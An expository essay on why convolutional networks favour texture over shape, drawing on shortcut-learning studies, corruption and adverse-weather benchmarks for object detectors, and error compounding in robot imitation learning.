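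Changing the training images can reverse the best choice. Suppose a developer takes a share p of them and gives each one the texture of a randomly chosen class. Texture then matches the label in half of the altered images, so over the whole training set it matches in

0.95(1 − p) + 0.50p = 0.95 − 0.45p

of cases. This falls below 0.90 once p exceeds one ninth, or about 11%, and from then on the best classifier follows shape. On unaltered photographs, however, it scores 90% instead of 95%.

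The calculation assumes that the network can't distinguish the images the developer altered from the rest. If the altered images look like paintings, a network could learn to use shape for paintings and texture for photographs. It would then still use texture for a robot's camera images, which look like photographs.

### The same example with real networks

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced a similar test called Colored MNIST, in which a network has to tell low handwritten digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). The researchers flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape matches its label only 75% of the time, and they colour each digit red or green. According to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020), which uses the same images, colour matches the label in 80% of one half of the training images and 90% of the other half, but in only 10% of the test images.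 A network that follows colour would therefore be right on 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images, while one that follows shape would be right on 75% of both. The 2019 paper also tested a training method that favours cues whose link to the label stays the same across the two halves. Networks trained this way relied less on colour, and they did worse on the training images but better on the test images.

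In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied in small steps how reliably texture indicated a photograph's class. They laid a faint texture over each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each class had its own texture, and they controlled how often it matched the photograph's label. They then tested two CNNs on photographs that carried the texture of a different class.

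| How often texture matched the label in training | Answers that followed texture in the test |
|---|---|
| 10% (chance level) | 7% |
| 25% | 29% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 100% |

The object in the photograph always matched the label, so a perfect classifier would have ignored the added texture. But even after training with uninformative textures, these CNNs identified only 30% of the objects in the test, so texture was often the more dependable cue for them. Lowering the quality of the training images while the texture still matched every label didn't help, and 98% of answers followed texture.

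Park and colleagues then trained the networks further on images in which texture predicted the label well. After one pass through these images, the networks first trained on uninformative textures followed texture 83% of the time, up from 7%. If a surface pattern happens to predict the labels in a robot developer's own images, further training on them could undo a pretrained network's shape bias.

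Keeping the pretrained network fixed doesn't stop a classifier from relying on texture. In experiments that trained only a final classifier, on raw pixels or on features from six pretrained networks, texture answers averaged 5% when textures were uninformative and 86% when they matched the class perfectly. One of the six networks was DINOv2, which some robot models use as an encoder.

### How far local patches go on ImageNet

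The percentages in the worked example are invented, so it doesn't show how reliable local cues are in real photographs. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, measured this by building CNNs that could use only local cues. They replaced most of the three-by-three filters in a ResNet-50 with single-pixel ones, so that each value in the last layer depends on one small patch of the image. The resulting network, a BagNet, scores every patch separately for each class and averages the scores. Because the average doesn't depend on where the patches are, a BagNet can't use how an object's parts fit together.

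Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested BagNets on ImageNet, then did the same with a stylised version in which every photograph has the texture of a randomly chosen painting. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The images are 224 pixels wide.

| Network | Patch size in pixels | ImageNet | Stylised ImageNet |
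|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 70.0 | 10.0 |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 80.3 | 29.3 |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| ResNet-50 | No such limit | 92.9 | 79.0 |

On ImageNet, a network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels reaches 70% top-5 accuracy, compared with 0.5% for guessing. Removing the restriction adds 23 percentage points on ImageNet but 69 on the stylised images, so ImageNet training rewards learning overall shape much less than stylised training does. Top-5 accuracy is a lenient measure, and the accuracy scores would be lower if only the first choice counted.

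Some of the useful patches are not texture. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets identified flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by the text on the cover. For the tench, a large fish, the strongest evidence was often fingers against a greenish background, because people tend to hold the fish up for photographs. A beak is a small piece of shape, and the fingers aren't part of the fish. These results fit the weaker version of premise 1, that standard CNNs depend on several kinds of local detail.

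BagNets score highly using only local patches, and some ordinary CNNs seem to work in a similar way. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images into textures that kept the local patterns but not the layout, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90% to 79%, while people found many of the images very hard to recognise. When they covered patches of an image, singly and together, patches more than 30 pixels apart affected VGG-16's output almost independently, as they would in a BagNet. Deeper networks, such as the larger ResNets, combined distant parts of the image more.

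### What each part of training contributes

How developers crop and alter training photographs also affects which cues predict the label. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested how much each part of the procedure contributes to texture bias.

One study first tested whether CNNs have particular difficulty learning shape by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images with conflicting cues, with either the shape or the texture as the correct label. In one set, each image showed a large letter made up of small copies of another letter, so naming the large letter and naming the small ones were equally solvable in principle. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with fewer images and less training. So the convolutional design doesn't stop a network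 from classifying by shape.

The researchers then trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different croppings and alterations, and measured its shape bias on the original cue-conflict images.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5 | 76.6 |
| Centre crops only | 28.4 | 70.7 |
| Random crops, with colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 |
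| The same, with blur and noise added | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| The same, with crops covering at least 64% of the photograph | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| The same, with alterations applied more often | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| The same, with training three times as long | 62.2 | 71.1 |

Standard training crops a random part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it, and enlarges the crop to full size. A small crop of a cat may contain fur but no outline. In the worked example, random cropping lowers the 90% for shape but has little effect on the 95% for texture. Switching to centre crops raised shape bias by 5 to 9 percentage points in all four networks tested.

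Colour distortion, blur and noise change how surfaces look but mostly preserve outlines, so they make texture a less reliable cue. Rotating the images by quarter turns, which affects both cues, made no difference.

Kim and colleagues criticise the cue-conflict score because it can rise simply when a network gets worse at recognising texture. This explains only part of the increase here. Between the first and last rows of the table, texture answers fell from 48% of all images to 23%, but shape answers also rose from 12% to 38%.

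The accuracy column helps explain why standard training has kept its texture bias. Random crops give ResNet-50 six more points of accuracy than centre crops, and the most shape-biased version in the table is more than five points less accurate than the standard one. Developers who choose settings by ImageNet accuracy will tend to favour texture, even without intending to. Shape bias and accuracy don't always conflict, though, since colour distortion slightly raised both.

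Hermann and colleagues also varied the training objective, the task that the network learns to perform. One method, SimCLR, uses no labels and trains a network to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same photograph. It gave ResNet-50 a shape bias of 37%, compared with 22% for ordinary training on labels. But training on labels with SimCLR's alterations gave 40%, so the alterations appear to explain the gain. Learning to predict how far an image had been rotated gave 32%, perhaps because a texture that looks the same from every angle does not help with that task. Another method without labels lowered the shape bias to 14%.

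Architecture also mattered less than the images. A ResNet-50 with every convolution replaced by attention, the operation that transformers use to compare parts of an image, had a shape bias of 20%, compared with 23% for the ordinary version. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored 15%, 20% and 37%. Among 16 accurate ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias. Even the texture-biased networks examined held plenty of shape information in their inner layers.

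Evidence from networks trained on ImageNet photographs suggests that the statistics of the training images matter most. Later encoders such as SigLIP and DINOv2 also learned from different images, so this evidence doesn't settle how much their design contributes.

### Why a held-out test misses the problem

Two networks can get the same test score by using different cues. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* with three CNNs of identical design. They trained the first on ordinary handwritten digits and the second on the same digits plus their negatives, in which light and dark are swapped. The third trained on the same images as the second, but each negative was labelled as the next digit up, so the network had to use brightness as well as shape. All three scored 99.5% on ordinary test digits, but on correctly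 labelled negatives they scored 28.3%, 99.5% and 0%, respectively.

The researchers repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10 photographs. The three networks scored between 75% and 80% on ordinary test images, and 39%, 79% and 4% on negatives. Here, shape competed with brightness or colour, which the third network's labels forced it to use. The experiment shows that networks with similar scores on ordinary test images can rely on different cues, but it doesn't show how often this happens when the labels don't force it.

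A held-out test can't show which cue a network uses because its images come from the same source as the training images. If texture matches the class in 95% of one set, it matches in about 95% of the other. The test counts correct answers, whichever cue produced them. In the worked example, the texture-follower would score 95% and the shape-follower 90%, so the test would favour the wrong network for the robot. A larger test set from the same source would only measure those two figures more precisely. To find out which cue a network uses, a developer needs images in which texture and shape indicate different classes.

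*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes texture bias as one case of a more general problem. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Its simplest example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so it did well on new images with the same layout but no better than chance once the shapes moved.

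Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. Test scans from the original hospitals contained the same tokens, so they couldn't expose the error. A robot maker could miss a similar error by testing on held-back images from the warehouse that supplied the training images.

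Even a tiny cue can displace shape. In *Adding biological constraints to CNNs makes image classification more human-like and robust*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2019) changed one pixel in each CIFAR-10 image, choosing its position and shade according to the image's class. VGG-16 and a 101-layer ResNet classified test images almost perfectly when the pixel was present. Without it, VGG-16 fell nearly to chance, and the ResNet did somewhat better but still far worse than with it. Training a network on unaltered photographs first made little difference. This is an extreme case, since real cameras don't add a pixel that identifies the class, but the networks made little use of the rest of the image even though it showed the whole object.

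### Whether the network is at fault

One objection is that if texture is the best cue in the training images, a network that follows it has solved its task, and the fault lies with the people who chose the images and the test. Much of the evidence supports this. In the worked example, the best possible classifier follows texture, and Hermann, Chen and Kornblith changed the bias substantially by altering only the images. Which cue counts as a shortcut also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images relied most on colour, which may well be the right cue for those images.

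Several experiments show that networks don't always learn the best classifier for their training data, so the objection is not fully convincing. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's reliability, or how well it predicts the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, ResNet-18 classified images that contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape helped predict the label. When the circle was much larger, the network relied too heavily on its colour, even if the square's colour was a better predictor. In another experiment, the network classified birds shown against different backgrounds and gave the backgrounds more weight than their reliability justified.

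Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for a simplified network with two layers. Let a be a cue's availability, meaning how strongly it registers in the input, and let μ be a number that grows with its reliability. The network is more sensitive to texture than to shape when

a(texture) · μ(texture) > a(shape) · μ(shape)

A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 80% of the time has a μ of 0.84. In the worked example, randomising the texture in a third of the images would lower its reliability to 80%, far past the point where the best classifier switches to shape. Even then, by this formula, the network would be more sensitive to texture if texture were just over 1.5 times as available as shape. The formula is only a rough guide because it assumes cues that vary along a bell curve, but it suggests that randomising one ninth of the images may be too little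 for a real network.

A network can rely on a shortcut even when another cue is always correct. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a simple linear model on 1,000 examples. One input always gave the correct answer. Another, the shortcut, was ten times as large but correct only 90% of the time, and the remaining inputs were random noise. The model classified every training example correctly, but it scored below 40%, worse than guessing, when the researchers reversed the shortcut so that it was correct only 10% of the time.

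The standard way of measuring and reducing error caused this. On data like these, it drives a linear model towards the solution that separates the classes by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. Because the shortcut is ten times as large, it needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect. The model used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the noise in the rest. Puli and colleagues found that a different error measure, which discourages overly large margins, reduced the problem in several image and language tasks. The training images stayed the same, so they can't have been the only cause.

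*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an even more one-sided preference for the simple cue in networks trained on one simple cue and several complex ones. Scrambling the simple cue reduced performance to chance, while scrambling the complex ones had no effect.

In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and CNNs to sort unfamiliar objects into five categories. In some experiments, shape was informative in 80% of the training images, while another cue, such as the colour of one segment, was informative in all of them. People generally relied on shape and overlooked the coloured segment. The CNNs often used the other cue, and used it more as it became more reliable. Even a CNN that had acquired a shape bias in earlier training lost it on the new images. Training statistics alone therefore don't determine which cues a learner uses,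 though in these experiments people's preference for shape led them to ignore the more reliable cue.

Most of these experiments use artificial cues, and it isn't clear that texture is more available than shape in ordinary photographs. Texture covers much more of an object's area than its outline does, which should favour texture, but CNNs learned shape at least as easily as texture in the experiment with large and small letters. The training images, including how developers crop and alter them, remain the best-supported explanation for texture bias, and the network's tendency to overuse easy cues probably adds to it.

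The objection affects the choice of remedy more than it affects premise 1. Premise 1 is about networks trained the standard way, and standard training includes the photographs, the cropping and the test. A robot that runs such a network has the same weakness whether the images or the learning method caused it. But if the images are mainly responsible, the robot's developer can keep the CNN and change the images it is trained on.

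## What changes between training images and a robot's surroundings

In the worked example with two cues, the robot's surroundings made texture useless and left shape as reliable as before. Premise 2 is that real surroundings are roughly like that, because surfaces and light change more than shapes do. This is often true of the objects themselves, but a network can use only the contours that reach the camera, and few do in the dark. The premise therefore has to hold for visible shape, and whether it does depends on the kind of change.

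### Four kinds of shift

| Shift | Examples | Texture | Visible shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Fog, glare, blur, sensor noise | Faint, hidden or overlaid with a false pattern | Also fainter, small contours first |
| Changed surfaces and light | New paint, snow cover, dusk | Different | Mostly intact in good light, lost in darkness |
| Changed viewpoint or layout | A higher camera, an overturned chair, a half-hidden sign | Mostly intact | Different or partly hidden |
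| Unfamiliar objects | A new model of car, an animal missing from the training images | Often new | Often new |

Geirhos and colleagues expected image corruption to damage texture but leave shape fairly stable. Gohari and colleagues, however, write that bad weather and poor light degrade both the fine textures and the clear edges that CNN detectors depend on.

In *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the shifts using real photographs. They searched the web for ten kinds of object with phrases such as "car+hotdog" and kept pictures that differed from the training images in only one respect: the object's shape, pose, texture or surroundings, or the weather. For a sixth shift, partial occlusion, they pasted animals, plants and people over about half of each object.

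In the first version of this benchmark, *OOD-CV* (2021), how much each change hurt depended on the task. A classifier lost 16% in unusual weather and 6.5% in unusual surroundings, and new shapes and poses hurt it more than new textures did. Faster R-CNN, a CNN detector, lost 37% in unusual surroundings, and changes in texture, surroundings and weather hurt it more than changes in shape or pose did. The detector result matters more for mobile robots, which mostly run detectors, and it supports the worry about appearance. But both results measure only how much damage a change does, and Premise 2 also depends on how often each change happens.

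### How researchers score corruption

Corruption is the easiest shift to test, because a program can add it to photographs that already have labels. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C, which applies each of 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs at five severities.

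| Group | Corruptions and typical causes |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (low light), shot noise (the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion blur (a fast-moving camera), zoom blur (a camera moving quickly towards an object) |
| Weather | Snow, frost on the lens, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion (stretching or squeezing of small regions), pixelation, JPEG compression |

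For each corruption c, the network's score is its Corruption Error:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

Here E(s, c) is the share of images that the network gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, and the sums run over the five severities. Fog makes objects harder to classify than a change in brightness does, so dividing by AlexNet's errors puts the corruptions on a comparable scale. The average of the 15 values is the mean Corruption Error, or mCE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

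A network can have a low mCE just because it is good at classifying images in general. Suppose a network gets 24% of clean images and 56% of foggy ones wrong, averaged over the severities, while AlexNet gets 44% and 80% wrong. The network's Corruption Error for fog is 56/80, or 70%. A second score, the relative Corruption Error, compares only the errors that the fog adds. For this network it is (56 − 24) / (80 − 44), or 89%, so most of its advantage over AlexNet is already present on clean images.

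The same thing happens with real networks. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, but its average relative error is 105%, which means corruption added slightly more errors for ResNet-50 than for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two designs.

Adding stylised images to ResNet-50's training lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C to 69.3%. But ResNeXt-50, a network of related design, reached 68.2% without any stylised images, so a lower mCE doesn't prove that a network uses shape more. None of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions gives an object a different surface, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a network would recognise a repainted tram.

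The test also depends on the corruptions being new to the network, which is why its makers discourage training on them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that the corruptions are not new to models trained on images from the web, because those images already include many noisy, blurred and foggy pictures. They designed six artificial distortions that are rare even online. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. They tested 58 vision models, along with 19 people in a laboratory, and the best models matched or outperformed the best people.

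A robot's developer benefits if the model was trained on foggy images, because ordinary fog is then no longer a shift from the training data. But the model's ImageNet-C score is weak evidence of how it would handle conditions missing from its training.

### The first corruption tests for driving

Michaelis, Mitzkus, Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, tested object detectors on the 15 corruptions, with self-driving cars in mind. A Faster R-CNN detector built on ResNet-50 kept 60% of its clean-image score on PASCAL VOC and 50% on COCO, both sets of everyday photographs. It kept only 33% on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects.

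The drop in the detector's performance had little to do with how much of the image changed. It still performed fairly well under fog and brightness changes, which alter almost every pixel but preserve local structure, while impulse noise, which alters only a few pixels, reduced its performance drastically. This fits the weaker version of premise 1, that standard CNNs depend on local detail.

The team then retrained the detector, either on stylised images alone or on ordinary and stylised images together. The table gives average precision in percent.

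| Training images | Cityscapes, clean | Cityscapes, corrupted | COCO, clean | COCO, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.4 | 12.2 | 36.3 | 18.2 |
| Stylised only | 28.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| Both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 20.4 |

Training on both sets gave the best results on corrupted images and lowered scores on clean ones only slightly. The share of its clean score that a detector keeps on corrupted images can be misleading. On COCO, the detector trained only on stylised images kept the largest share, 66%, but did worse on corrupted images than the ordinary detector.

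The gains were much smaller in real weather. Michaelis and colleagues trained detectors on clear-weather images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving videos. Adding stylised images raised the score from 27.6 to 28.0 in rain and from 23.6 to 24.2 in snow. A detector trained on daytime images improved from 21.5 to 22.5 at night. The rain test was mild because many images labelled as rainy showed only wet roads. The score rose more in dense computer-generated fog, from 18.7 to 26.2.

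The team took these results as evidence that robustness to artificial corruption carries over to natural conditions. Performance improved every time, but a gain of one point or less on real roads wouldn't change what a car can safely do.

### Detectors trained in clear weather

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on images of real roads in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC, a set of driving images taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The table shows the percentage of its clear-weather score that each detector lost, with any improvement counted as zero.

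| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (small) | 0 | 29 | 24 | 58 |
| YOLOv8m | 0 | 25 | 23 | 53 |
| YOLO11m | 0 | 24 | 24 | 54 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0 | 19 | 16 | 50 |
| DETR (transformer) | 3 | 35 | 24 | 63 |

DETR scored only 28% even in clear weather, less than half what the two larger YOLO models scored, so its losses are a poor guide to transformers in general.

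The losses also varied by type of object, and were smallest for cars and largest for buses and trucks. The number of training examples fits this pattern better than the explanation from Mahin and colleagues, who suggest that cars remain recognisable because they are large and have a distinctive structure. A bus is larger than a car and keeps its shape just as well in the dark.

| Object | Labelled examples in training | Loss at night (%) |
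|---|---|---|
| Car | 139,549 | 22–34 |
| Person | 16,784 | 35–49 |
| Truck | 7,424 | 73–91 |
| Bus | 2,732 | 77–88 |

The night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, so the figures in the last two rows are rough. The comparison also mixes the effects of weather and location, because BDD100K comes from American roads and ACDC from Swiss ones. ACDC includes matching views in normal conditions, and testing on those would have separated the two effects.

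The negligible loss in fog is surprising, given that YOLOv8 scored only 17% on a foggy highway in the tests by Gohari and colleagues. Distance may explain part of the difference. In the usual model of fog, the share of an object's light that reaches a camera d metres away is

t = e^(−βd)

where β is the density of the fog. Grey light scattered by the fog makes up the rest. At a β of 0.02 per metre, 61% of the light arrives from an object 25 metres away, but only 14% from one 100 metres away. Contrast shrinks by the same factor in an outline as in a brick pattern. A bold outline stays visible for longer because it had more contrast to begin with. On a highway, where a driver needs to see far ahead, even the bold outlines may disappear.

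Both teams found that darkness lowered scores the most. On an unlit highway, YOLOv8 scored 13% and the two large transformer models about 26%. Gohari and colleagues attribute this to motion blur at high speed combined with the loss of contrast. Too much light also lowered scores. On their campus route, YOLOv8 scored 42% in good light, 37% in fog and 30% in direct sunlight, though each figure comes from only 30 images.

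### Mapping where a detector stops working

Comparisons between separate sets of photographs can't hold the scene constant. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did so by editing the same 7,481 street images from KITTI, another driving data set. The edits added fog, darkness, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, each at up to nine strengths, alone and in combinations of two or three, for a total of 4,201 settings. Every vehicle kept its shape and position while the air, light and surfaces changed, much as premise 2 describes.

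They scored each detector by

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of vehicles found, FP the number of false detections and FN the number of vehicles missed. A detector passed a setting if its F1 was at least 0.65.

| Detector | F1 in clear conditions | Settings passed |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.78 | 3,007 (72%) |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.73 | 2,266 (54%) |
| RT-DETR-L (transformer) | 0.70 | 489 (12%) |

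The detectors often failed even though no vehicle had changed shape. This doesn't refute premise 2, because darkness and fog also wipe out contours, but it shows that a constant shape is little guarantee of detection. RT-DETR-L started close to the pass mark, which partly explains its low count. In the strongest darkness with medium fog, it scored 0.667 and passed, while YOLO11s scored 0.643 and failed. A ranking made in clear weather can therefore be wrong for darkness and fog.

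A detector's own confidence can't reveal these limits, since a vehicle that it misses never receives a score. Testing every setting is slow, however. The team's method, ALONSO, finds the boundary between passing and failing with fewer tests:

1. It measures F1 at a few widely spaced settings.
2. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score at untested settings and the uncertainty of each estimate, on the assumption that similar settings give similar scores.
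3. It tests the setting that should remove the most doubt about which other settings pass.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until few doubtful settings remain.

With three conditions varying at once, this took 69 tests on average instead of 729. However, each boundary applies to only one detector. When Li, Cao and colleagues used one detector's boundary to predict another's results, 34.5% of the predictions were wrong, compared with 1% when they used the detector's own boundary. For new views along a known drive, the method predicted 78% of results correctly without testing the new view, and 82% after four tests. All the weather was computer-generated, and the researchers say it is still unknown whether such boundaries apply to real weather on new routes.

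### Approaching a stop sign

A detector on a moving vehicle also has to be right early enough. Researchers at NIST, the US standards agency, tested this with a simulated car driving towards a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculated the stopping distance in metres as

distance = s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f)

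where s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. The first term is the distance covered before braking starts and the second the braking distance. They set the limit at 25.55 metres for a dry road. By then, the average confidence of five detectors had to reach 0.75.

The first round covered 972 scenarios, which combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of occlusion. A second round added 1,056 scenarios with harsher weather and other obstacles. Among the weather conditions, fog and a low sun did the most harm. Four individual runs, three of them simulated, show how surface changes compare with occlusion.

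| Conditions | Average confidence at the stopping distance | Distance at which confidence was high enough |
|---|---|---|
| Sign with altered texture, colour and contrast, clear weather | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Normal sign partly behind an ambulance, clear weather | 0 | Under 14 m |
| Altered sign, dense fog and low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |
| Real car at 25 miles per hour, person partly hiding the sign | 0 | About 13 m |

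The altered sign comes closest to premise 2. It was still an octagon, in full view on a clear day, but the detectors' confidence fluctuated until the car was very close. The lower contrast may also have made the sign's contours harder to see, so texture and colour weren't necessarily the whole cause. The ambulance hid part of the sign's outline without changing its surface, and at the stopping distance the detectors didn't recognise the sign at all.

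These are single runs, so they don't establish which problem is worse in general. The simulator's weather is also simplified, and its camera shows no motion blur. Still, the test drives with a real car produced similar failures. In one drive at 10 miles per hour, again with a person partly blocking the sign, confidence dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at 10 metres before recovering.

### Hard cases for premise 2

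A new advertisement on a tram can change most of the surface that a camera sees, while the roofline, windows and doors stay where they were. Snow on a car hides the paint and leaves the general form, but it also rounds off the mirrors, lights and wheel arches. A CNN that depends on small pieces of contour loses those along with the texture, so it would need to use the car's overall form.

Even an intact shape may not be enough to tell two classes apart. Trains and buses, for example, are both long and boxy, with rows of windows. Li, Cao and colleagues report that in a night scene from ACDC, Faster R-CNN drew an accurate bounding box around a train but labelled it a bus with a confidence of 0.999.

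Outlines are sometimes misleading, as when a van has cyclists printed on its back. A person can tell that the cyclists are a picture because they are flat and move with the van.

In other cases, the outline changes while the surface stays the same. A towel can hang from a hook, lie folded or sit in a heap, and its weave changes least. A large box hides the chest of the person carrying it and adds corners to their outline. From directly above, a chair looks like little more than a square, and a pedestrian looks like a head with shoulders. Stylised training is a poor remedy for these changes, since Zhao and colleagues found that it didn't help with new shapes and poses.

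Some tasks depend on surface appearance rather than shape. Black ice changes a road's sheen but not its shape. By the formula that Vassilev and colleagues use, a car travelling at 30 miles per hour with a one-second reaction time needs 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt, 51 metres on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.25, and about 107 metres at 0.1, the lowest coefficient they list for wet or icy asphalt. Wet floors pose the same problem for indoor robots. A glass door may have no visible contours except its frame, and the other contours in the image belong to whatever is behind the glass or reflected in it. Fruit often ripens without changing its outline.

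A robot can still identify objects by shape in some of these cases. A picking robot, for example, could find a tomato by its shape and judge its ripeness by its colour. But training the network to ignore surfaces could remove the colour information the robot needs to judge ripeness.

### Where a preference for shape could help

In principle, shape helps most when an object's surface has changed, the light is good enough to show its contours, and those contours distinguish it from other classes. Examples are new paint, unfamiliar packaging on a rigid box, and light snow. The same applies to some unfamiliar objects, such as a new car model that still has the general form of a car. It doesn't apply to an object from a class the network has never learned, because the network would probably assign it to the known class with the most similar outline.

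A preference for shape can also help when images are mildly corrupted. Thin fog, slight blur and moderate noise spoil fine detail before they hide large contours. A network would have to use overall form, since small contours disappear along with the texture. In darkness, strong glare or dense fog, the preference helps little because little of an object's shape is visible. It could even do harm when the viewpoint changes or something hides part of an object, unless the network has learned what the object looks like from many angles and when partly hidden.

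Whether the preference pays off overall depends on how common these situations are. In the worked example, texture was right for 95% of ordinary images and shape for 90%. Suppose that a share q of the objects a robot meets have changed, and that for those objects texture is right half the time and shape a fraction x of the time. Following shape then gives higher accuracy overall if

q > 0.05 / (x − 0.45)

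provided that x is above 0.45. If the change leaves shape as reliable as before, at 0.90, shape wins once more than one object in nine has changed. If the change also hides contours and lowers x to 0.60, the share has to exceed one in three. At 0.50, when shape is no better than a guess, following shape never gives higher accuracy. The driving studies measured how badly detectors do in each condition, but not how often a robot meets it, so a developer would have to estimate q from the robot's own routes or workplace.

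## How robust a robot's vision has to be

How often a robot's surroundings change partly determines how many mistakes its vision makes, but not how many the robot can tolerate. Premise 3 is that a robot can tolerate fewer mistakes than a photo classifier because it acts on what it sees. A mistake affects how a gripper or a car moves, and the next image comes from wherever that movement led. The strength of the premise depends on whether the robot can recover from a mistake and whether its mistakes are isolated or consecutive.

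### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Many robots learn by imitation. A person demonstrates a task, and a network learns to choose the action the person took in each situation. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats each image and its paired action as a labelled example, much as standard training treats a photograph and its class.

The demonstrations only cover situations that a skilled person gets into. If the network steers a car slightly too far to the left, the camera shows the road from an angle that the demonstrator never drove at, and another mistake becomes more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that because a learned policy influences its own future inputs, its extra cost can grow with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives their bound, up to a constant factor,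 as

J(expert) − J(learner) ≲ min(H, εH²)

Here J is the expected total reward, H is the number of steps, and ε is the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert's. The bound assumes that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation.

The square comes from the possibility that the learner never gets back on track. Suppose its first mistake comes at step t, which has a probability of ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and spoils that step and all the later ones. The expected number of spoiled steps is then

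Hε + (H − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(H−1)

For small ε this is roughly εH²/2. With an error probability of 0.1% per step and a task of 100 steps, the robot spoils 4.9 steps on average. If it could recover at once from every mistake, it would spoil only 0.1 steps on average. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises these averages to 18.8 and 0.2.

Real robots fall somewhere between the two. An arm that drops a parcel and picks it up again is close to the second case, while a car that has left the road is in the first. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that Ross and Bagnell also showed that the quadratic error bound can't be improved for behaviour cloning in general. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, letting the learner ask the expert what to do during training doesn't help in the worst case,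 but that case is a task constructed to make mistakes compound.

The growth can be even faster when actions are continuous, as with steering angles or joint speeds. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) argues that on some seemingly benign tasks, a robot's error when it acts on its own can exceed its error on the expert's demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the task's length. This result also doesn't show how often robots face such tasks.

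These results support premise 3, but they support the case for shape bias less strongly. The quantity ε includes only wrong actions, so misreading an image doesn't increase it if the robot would have taken the same action anyway. Also, when a robot drifts off course, the resulting shift in what it sees is mainly a change of viewpoint, which alters an object's visible shape more than its texture.

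### Why average accuracy is not enough

Counting mistakes is enough to evaluate a photo classifier, because the photos are unrelated. A robot's camera takes many pictures of the same scene, so missing an object in one frame rarely matters if the detector finds it in the next, but missing it in many frames in a row is dangerous.

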